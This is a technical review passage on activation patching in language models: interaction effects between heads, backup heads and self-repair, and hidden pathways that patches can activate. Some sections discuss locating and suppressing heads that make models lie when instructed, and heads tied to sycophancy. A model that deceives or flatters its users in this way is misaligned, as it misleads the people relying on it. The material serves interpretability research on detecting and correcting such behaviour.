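Simple directions seem to survive translation better than whole states. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, a steering direction is a difference between two states, so the constant b cancels and only M is needed:

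(M h + b) − (M h′ + b) = M(h − h′)

*VERS* (2026) reports that a direction from Qwen3-1.7B, mapped into larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters, shortened their reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The steering strength had to be tuned for each model, and all the models belong to one family. Steering adds the direction to the receiving model's own state, so an imperfect map distorts only what is added. If the mapped state replaced the model's own, the errors would distort everything the later layers receive.

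Transferring a patch on individual heads would also require finding the corresponding heads in the second model. A map between residual streams can translate what a head writes, zW, but it doesn't identify the head whose output the translated vector should replace. If the second model splits the same work across several heads, there may be no such head.

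## Why can single-head scores miss the heads that matter?

A score from patching or ablating one head at a time depends on what the other heads are doing. A head can score zero because it does nothing, but also because another head does the same job, or because its contribution has no effect unless a second head is also patched.

### Two heads, two rules

A model could have two heads, A and B, that both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the model's output is the larger of the two values, max(A, B), either head is enough to produce the behaviour. If the output is the product A × B, the behaviour needs both heads. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these structures to OR and AND gates.

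Noising head A sets it to 0 in the clean run, and denoising it sets it to 1 in the corrupted run.

| Output rule | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with A noised | Corrupted run with A denoised | Effect of noising | Effect of denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the output is the maximum of A and B, noising A alone changes nothing because B still supplies a 1. The same holds for B, so noising one head at a time would find neither, although noising both takes the output from 1 to 0. If the output is the product, noising one head at a time finds both, but denoising one at a time finds neither because the other head is still at 0.

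The same problem arises when suppressing a behaviour. Suppose either of two heads can make a model lie. Patching an honest output into one of them doesn't stop the lie, so single-head scores miss both. A leave-one-out search finds both, because the lie disappears when both are patched and returns when either is left out. If the lie needs both heads, single-head scores find them, but a leave-one-out search like Campbell and colleagues' misses them.

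### The interaction term

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a formula for the difference between noising and denoising. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M a head. Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt when the head has its value from the corrupted run. They define three quantities:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

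INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what the output loses when the researcher noises the head. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what the output gains when the researcher denoises it. The interaction effect (INT) is the difference between the two, so

NIE = PIE + INT

For the maximum, INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and PIE = 1, which gives NIE = 0. For the product, INT = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 and PIE = 0, which gives NIE = 1. Both results match the table.

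Each of the two quantities measures the head's effect against a particular background, and INT measures how much that effect changes with the background. Calling the other run clean would swap the two quantities and flip their signs, so "pure" doesn't mean that denoising shows the head's true effect.

Campbell and colleagues patched in both directions, so the same calculation works for their figures, with the 46 heads as one component and the honest run as the clean run. With the original lying instruction and statements about scientific facts, NIE is 76.7 percentage points and PIE is 78.6, so the interaction is only −1.9. With the "deceptive manner" instruction and statements about companies, NIE is 3.1 and PIE is 95.4, so the interaction is −92.3. This is close to the pattern of the maximum, because either honest outputs from the 46 heads or an honest state in the rest of the model was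 enough for right answers. Some of this interaction may be an artifact of measuring accuracy, which can't rise above 100%.

### Why transformers produce interactions

Patching one head leaves most of the residual stream at that layer unchanged. Earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer still contribute their values from the recipient run, and later layers apply nonlinear functions to the total.

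For example, suppose a neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1.5, and the patched head and the rest of the model each supply 1. As with the product, neither activates the neuron alone, but both together do. Attention can produce the opposite pattern. If one head has already raised a later head's attention weight on a position to 0.99, a second head that favours the same position can add almost nothing, although it could have produced most of that weight by itself.

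Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the difference between the two runs in what the head writes, δ_B is the difference in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the states between the runs. The interaction is zero if the head or its bypass is the same in both runs, or if the later layers respond linearly. The formula resembles the error term of attribution patching, but that term involves only the head's own change. Exact patching removes the error of the linear estimate and leaves the interaction in place.

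### How far the rankings disagree

The formula implies that closely matched prompts should produce small interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked this by ranking all of a model's heads by NIE and again by PIE, and calculating the correlation between the two rankings:

| Task | Model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
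| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | Three new names, none repeated | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 medium | Three new names, none repeated | 0.15 |

On a task about completing a later year, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Closely matched prompts avoid the disagreement but miss relevant heads. When the prompts differed only in that the names were swapped, both rankings left out all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name.

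With three new names, the effects of denoising and noising in GPT-2 small differ most for one of the most important heads, name mover head 9 in layer 9. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, ranking it 12th. Its interaction effect is −2.281.

The nine heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Noising ranks all of them among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranks them between 19th and 139th, with only one in the top 26. Restoring one of these heads in a prompt without a repeated name has little effect, because the other heads it works with have nothing to process.

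Researchers sometimes test search methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, so a search method could succeed on this benchmark and still fail on a trained model.

### Why a set differs from the sum of its heads

Patching several heads together adds interactions between them. If Y(C) is the output of the clean run with every head in the set C noised, and Y(∅) is the output with none noised, then

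Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the single heads and the second over every group T of two or more heads in the set. For two heads, xINT is the effect of noising both minus the sum of their separate effects. It is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 for the maximum and 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 for the product. A positive value means each head matters more once the other is noised.

The circuit for indirect object identification shows how large this term can be. Noising its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone. The group interaction is therefore about −2.5. The 118 heads push the output towards the right name while the circuit works, but towards the wrong one when the circuit is noised.

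Measuring every interaction isn't feasible. A set of 46 heads contains 1,035 pairs and about 70 trillion groups of two or more. Running the search in both directions would solve the two toy cases, but not every case. Suppose that three heads each output 0 or 1, and the model's output follows the majority. In the clean run all three output 1, so noising one leaves two 1s and the model's output doesn't change. In the corrupted run all three output 0, so denoising one leaves two 0s and the model's output still doesn't change. NIE, PIE and INT are therefore all zero for each head, although the three heads together determine the output.

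Greedy addition has the same weakness. If a lie disappears only when two heads are both patched, patching either one alone brings no improvement, so the search rejects each head and never tries the pair. A search that starts from the full patch and removes heads would keep both, as long as the full patch works.

Single-head scores often identify enough heads to suppress a behaviour, as they did with Chen and colleagues' opinion heads. But adding up the scores of individual heads doesn't predict the effect of patching those heads together.

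### Backup heads

The backup name movers are the best-known heads that single-head scores can miss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that knocking out GPT-2 small's three name movers changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Knocking out the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

They also prove that no score based on one head at a time in the intact model can reliably find such heads. Suppose the output is max(A, B), with A = 2 and B = 1, and a third head, N, also has the value 1 but never affects the output. Removing B or changing it slightly leaves the output at 2, so B's ablation effect and gradient are both zero. N has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as B, even though B determines the output once A is removed.

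Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads:

score(u) = effect of removing u without the known heads − effect of removing u with them in place

This takes two runs per candidate, however many interactions connect it to the known heads. On the name mover task, the score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94.1% of the time. The best score from the intact model reached 66.5%, and measuring importance only after the removal reached at most 76.7%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure from 94.1% to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. The method requires a researcher to know the main heads in advance.

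"Backup" covers several kinds of head. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the name movers, the effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. Head 2 in layer 11 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But three heads that behave like name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they contribute in parallel rather than as substitutes.

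### Self-repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they measured the direct and total effects of each attention layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because this ablation also deprives later layers of input.

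In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

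Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete, and its size varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

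Part of the effect occurs without any component reacting to the removal. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number makes everything else larger. If the stream shrinks by 2% and the correct token's logit is 20, the logit gains about 0.4. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough indication.

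Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. These findings made them doubt that models have learned to repair themselves. Ablation puts a network into states that never occur in ordinary use, and the apparent repair may be a by-product.

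### Repair or a released counterweight?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues more generally that apparent self-repair is the release of a counterweight, a component that already opposes the signal in the intact model. When the signal weakens, the opposition weakens in proportion. An ablation experiment compares only two states, with the signal and without it, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that was already opposing the signal.

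To separate the two, they varied the signal in steps. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons, the "core", accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Each statement had a partner with the opposite truth value, and the dose λ sets how much of the original signal the core keeps. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at 0 the midpoint between the two statements, and at −1 the partner's value. The claim is that a later component r contributes

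E(λ) = own + γλ

to the right verdict, where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is a fixed slope. A negative γ makes the component a counterweight, and a positive γ makes it a relay, which passes the signal on.

For one Gemma neuron, the fitted line on true statements gives −1.06 at λ = 1, −0.33 at λ = 0 and +0.40 at λ = −1. The neuron works against the right verdict in the intact model (λ = 1). Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) improves its contribution by 0.73, which looks like repair to anyone who sees only the two endpoints.

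Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. They then tested the fitted lines at two doses not used for fitting, and the typical error was 9% of a component's range. But both doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve through the same points predicted the results with about a sixth of the squared error. The result is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't rule out a gradual recruitment of backups. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show that the relationship is a straight line rather than another smooth curve.

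Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name mover circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One had a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest, and earlier work had already identified it as a copy suppression head, which lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. The five backup name movers among the seven had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. When the researchers left the normal dose out of the fit, two of the seven heads no longer followed the law, and a head that the core can't influence did.

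This experiment also changed only two of the three name movers, so it differs from the knockout that first revealed the backups. Head 2 in layer 10 has an effect of 0.05 with the name movers in place and 0.31 without them, which two explanations fit equally well. The head may switch on only when needed, or it may always contribute 0.31 and lose 0.26 of that to an opposing influence from the name movers. With half the signal gone, this second, counterweight account predicts an effect of about 0.18, while a head that switches on late would still be near 0.05.

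Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the parts of self-repair separately. They removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL and compared the resulting loss with the loss expected if nothing else had changed. The model recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 and changes in all other heads and feed-forward layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Released suppression therefore explains only about a third of the self-repair here. The 0.51 may not all be recruitment, since it is a net figure that may include counterweights outside the copy suppression heads.

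Normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the change Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results are compatible because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its partner's doesn't have to.

Self-repair may also depend on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family after damage that should have caused a loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. Pandey attributed a failed ablation test in two 70-billion-parameter models to redundancy, but on the name task, at least, larger models compensate less.

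Both accounts have the same consequence for choosing heads. A fixed negative slope is itself an interaction, because the component's effect depends on the state of the core. Ablating the core alone underestimates the core's effect, and a component scores near zero in the intact model if its own contribution happens to cancel its opposition to the core.

### Redundancy in sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for backup heads in sycophancy. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations with social pressure to agree, using system prompts that told it to play one of three characters. One agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. They then zero-ablated 96 heads in six layers and used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved. This measure registers any change in the output, not only in agreement.

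For the warm character, they also removed heads in pairs:

| Heads removed (layer, head) | Effect of removing both | Sum of the separate effects | Ratio | Jain and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 9 and 22, 3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Cooperating |
| 22, 10 and 22, 11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Redundant |
| 22, 9 and 18, 5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | Redundant |
| 22, 3 and 18, 5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | Redundant |

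Jain and colleagues describe heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 and head 5 in layer 18 as backups for one another, but the results suggest that these heads partly cancel each other. If two heads back each other up, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In all three pairs, removing both did less damage than that sum, and even less than removing the more important head alone.

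The ratios could also arise without any interaction. For small changes, KL divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the change in the logits and F is a matrix that depends on the output probabilities. If the changes from two heads simply add up, then

KL(both) ≈ KL₁ + KL₂ + δ₁ᵀFδ₂

The last term is positive if the heads change the output in similar directions and negative if they change it in opposite ones. It can make the ratio anything between 0 and 2, and the ratios for all pairs in the table lie in that range. Measuring the logit difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing answer would avoid this ambiguity.

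A different experiment gives better evidence of redundancy. Jain and colleagues added eight directions associated with a character to the residual stream of a neutral run. On average, this reproduced 98% of the shift for the approval-seeking character, 86% for the warm one, and only 40% for the one that avoids conflict, though the results for the last two varied widely. Removing such directions from runs that had the character produced at most 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Directions that are sufficient but not necessary match the pattern of the maximum. However, the 7% is hard to interpret, because zeroing a layer destroys far more than the character, so even a small fraction of that effect could account for much of the character's influence.

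They also found that removing head 7 in layer 30 disrupted the warm character 2.34 times as much as the other two characters, although six measures based mainly on where heads attend and how strongly they write had not singled it out. Zero ablation of this head changed the output far more than mean ablation did. They call it the most sycophancy-specific head they tested for that reason, but the result suggests the opposite, because it means the head's average output can largely replace its real one. Head 12 in layer 26 showed the largest shift in attention for all three characters, yet removing it barely changed the output. Choosing heads by their attention patterns would therefore have kept head 12 and missed head 7.

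## Can a patch work by a route the model does not normally use?

A patch can produce the donor's answer through neurons or directions that stay inactive in every ordinary run. Researchers have built networks in which this happens, and they disagree about whether a case in GPT-2 small is an example. Patching whole head outputs avoids the best-known form of the problem, but replacing the outputs of only some heads can still create states that no prompt produces.

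### Mixing two runs

Suppose two heads detect whether the user has stated an opinion. Each outputs 1 if so and 0 if not, so the pair is always (1, 1) or (0, 0). If the user has stated an opinion and we replace only the first head's output with its output from a run without one, the pair becomes (0, 1). Each value is normal by itself, but the combination never occurs without patching, so training never shaped how later layers respond to it.

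Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such mixtures are hard to avoid. If the natural states (those that real inputs produce) fill a disc of radius r around the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Mixing is guaranteed to stay within the set of natural states only if every coordinate can vary independently of the others. The same reasoning applies to blocks of coordinates, such as head outputs. Heads in one layer read the same residual stream, so their outputs are unlikely to be independent.

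A patch that moves activations outside the natural set is often harmless. For example, a change v doesn't affect what later weights W compute if Wv = 0. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. They stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway doesn't matter if the goal is only to change the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally produces that output.

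In their example, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three neurons is above zero. The third neuron computes

n₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is zero for every natural state. The two natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third neuron now outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the decision flips to A entirely through a neuron that no natural state activates. Adding the same vector to the second B state also flips the decision, but through the first neuron, which class A normally uses. The output alone doesn't distinguish the two routes.

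A hidden pathway can also cause unintended behaviour in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context signal and a third class, C. When the signal is below 0.75, the patched network answers A as intended, so a test only in that range would miss that it answers C between 0.75 and 1. Without the patch, a signal of that strength never produces C.

### Zeros, averages and matched prompts

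*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that ablation can damage a model. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state it never encountered in training.

To separate the two, they trained a constant replacement for each component that changes the model's predictions as little as possible. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so this replacement deletes everything. If another replacement that is independent of the prompt does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. They tested heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification:

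| Replacement value | Share of the damage that the best constant avoids (median) | Rank correlation with the matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 88.9% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt of the same task | 82.3% | 0.828 |
| Average over the task | 67.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a matched prompt with other names | 11.1% | 1 |

Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component is therefore spoofing. Averages do better, but they are not always states the model normally produces. In Grant and colleagues' network, the two class A states average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a score of zero, so the network does not assign it to class A. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls averages and values from other prompts more principled choices, but in Li and Janson's test, values from random prompts did nearly as badly as zeros.

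Matched prompts do best, although the comparison is biased in their favour: they share most of their words with the original prompt, so their activations may still carry useful information about it. In a suppression patch, the researcher also intends some spoofing, because the model is meant to behave as it would on the donor prompt. The concern is that the patch may insert information that conflicts with what the other components still carry.

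The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with an average doesn't always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

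### A three-neuron illusion

Patching can also target one direction within an activation. With a direction v of length 1 and the states h_R and h_D of the recipient and donor runs, the patched state is

h = h_R + (v·h_D − v·h_R) v

The patch sets the state's component along v to the donor's value and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can activate a route the network doesn't normally use.

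Their smallest example has one input x, three neurons and one output y:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. Neuron h₁ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron h₂ is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. With an input of 1 in the recipient run and 5 in the donor run, patching has these effects:

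| What the researcher patches | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, both whole | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the donor's output without changing h₃. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, the disconnected neuron. The patch spreads this difference equally over h₁ and the dormant neuron h₂, which moves h₂ from 0 to 2 and so changes the output. Patching the full values of both neurons has no effect on the output, because h₂ is also 0 in the donor run.

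### The feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in indirect object identification. They patched between sentences that differ only in which of the two names comes first. They chose the patching direction using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model give the wrong name.

They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the feed-forward network in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward network has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its hidden activations are disconnected. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues treated a direction as disconnected if the name mover heads' queries don't read it. The figures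 give the average fall in the logit difference on new sentences:

| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching a single direction in that layer removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect vanished when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, as in the three-neuron network. The residual-stream direction kept its effect, so Makelov and colleagues accept that it genuinely carries the name order.

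They expect the illusion to be common. When two components communicate through the residual stream, any feed-forward layer between them receives the signal and can write to the direction the later component reads. The layer therefore probably contains a direction that combines a response to the signal with an effect on the later component, whether or not the model uses the layer for the task. In GPT-2 small, they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

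### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their most fundamental argument is that a network's activations have no privileged axes. The three-neuron network can equally well be described as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that rotating the hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction take over the role of h₃. Wu, Geiger and colleagues conclude that which direction counts as genuine depends on the description, and that a patch that works reveals a real causal property of the network. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix feed-forward activations with the residual stream, although the two have different functions.

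Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. The direction (0, 0, 1), which is h₃, has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but the patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so there is no loss. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, because the network has a single output, which leaves only one possible remainder. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has 768 outputs, so the result there doesn't have this flaw.

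Their third objection is that the 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A large percentage effect can reflect a tiny change in probability. If the right answer's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, that would count as an effect of about 50%. The change here is larger, because GPT-2 small normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components normally share the signal, so three effects of this size would together change the answer.

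The reply is more convincing on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Training can make such a direction produce one particular answer, and nothing suggests that it would work for other facts.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence but dispute what a partial effect in the feed-forward layer would mean. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found directions that changed the answer in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues concede that the feed-forward layer could contain two meaningful parts that normally cancel, which patching the whole layer can't reveal, but they think this is unlikely. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported partial effect as evidence of latent causal structure. Under either interpretation, the layer as a whole does not pass on the name order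 in a way that helps change the answer, so the 46.7% does not measure the layer's contribution in an ordinary run.

### Training for a larger effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how one direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the donor and recipient states, and w the gradient of the logit difference. If the network responds linearly, patching along a direction d has the effect

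e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The effects of patching each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction scores higher than the whole state because it also moves the state along the second coordinate, where the two runs don't differ, not because it isolates the concept more cleanly. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and the new w has an effect of 0.5, which is Makelov and colleagues'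 illusion.

Training directions to produce a larger effect favours those that work by a route the model does not normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models at the final state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole prompt. Directions trained in the usual way, to maximise the effect, had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of patching the whole state, depending on the model, and the excess remained on new test pairs. When they changed only the training objective, so that directions were trained to match the whole-state effect, the median difference from that effect was 3.0%.

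In six smaller models, patching the usual directions had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching these directions changed the output, although patching the whole state did not significantly shift it the intended way, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

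Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole state shows how large the effect is, but not which route produces it. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the size of the effect does not reveal that the direction is illusory.

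### What changes when researchers patch whole heads

Replacing a complete head output gives every direction in it the value from a real run. A direction that is the same in both runs stays the same, so the patch can't spread a difference from a disconnected part to a dormant one. This objection therefore doesn't apply to the lying and sycophancy patches that copy complete head outputs, but it can apply to patches that use trained directions within heads. Disconnected directions are less of a concern in a head than in a feed-forward layer, because a head in GPT-2 small turns 64 numbers into 768. Unless the head's weights are degenerate, every change in its output reaches the residual stream, although the change may have no effect on later layers.

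The problem can return one level up, between heads. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations and the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

Suppose h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two heads. In every natural state they are equal, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect y. The recipient's state is (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the donor's is (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Replacing the second head's output with the donor's gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, which matches the donor. Recovery is 1, although this head never affects the answer in an ordinary run. Patching both heads gives (3, 3, 1, 1) and has no effect on y. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation is common enough, as the counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments show.

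Choosing heads by their effect can favour a subset that has more effect than the full set, much as training does for directions. Patching the 46 heads that Campbell and colleagues selected this way raised accuracy on scientific facts by about 19 percentage points more than patching all 320 heads in the same layers. This extra gain depends on leaving the other 274 heads in their lying state, so it comes from a mixture of an honest and a lying run, though that doesn't prove that the 46 heads work by a route the model does not normally use.

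A mixed run can change the output more than the donor run does, even without any selection. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the complete states of the two words that carry a film review's sentiment. In two layers, this changed the output about 1.2 times as much as swapping the whole review did.

### How common are hidden routes?

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work by a route the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all their test prompts, and switching them off shows exactly which successful patches depend on them.

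Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect patches that succeed by the wrong route. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures detected these successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because the wrong-route states tended to be closer to natural ones than the states from genuine successes. This weakens checks like the one in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which reports that interventions left activations at a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and concludes that unnatural states can't explain the effects. Natural activations at the same positions were so similar to each other (usually 0.997 or higher) that cosine similarity could reveal little about whether a patched state was unnatural.

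Liu and Chen found that a test further downstream worked better. They limited every later neuron to the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. When only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, the AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, and no variant of the test was reliable in all three.

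In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a verb agreement task where Liu and Chen had barred the training from using the genuine signal. That restriction makes unusual routes more likely, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary patches. The test can also miss unnatural combinations, so the share of successful interventions that used hidden routes in GPT-2 and Pythia could be higher than 0.8%.

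### Checks

| Source | Proposed checks |
|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues | Remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch again. Compare how much natural activations vary along each part. Prefer the residual stream, and confirm the direction's role with other experiments. |
| Wu and colleagues | Train directions on many examples and test them on others. Report how often the answer changes, not only the logits. |
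| Tanyel and Ayvaz | Report the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, alone or with one other part of the sentence, and the ratio between the two effects. Repeat the patch with later attention weights frozen. |
| Grant and colleagues | Report departures from natural states and test in several contexts. Project the patched state back onto natural ones, and look for neurons that only the patch activates. When training a direction, penalise unnatural states. |
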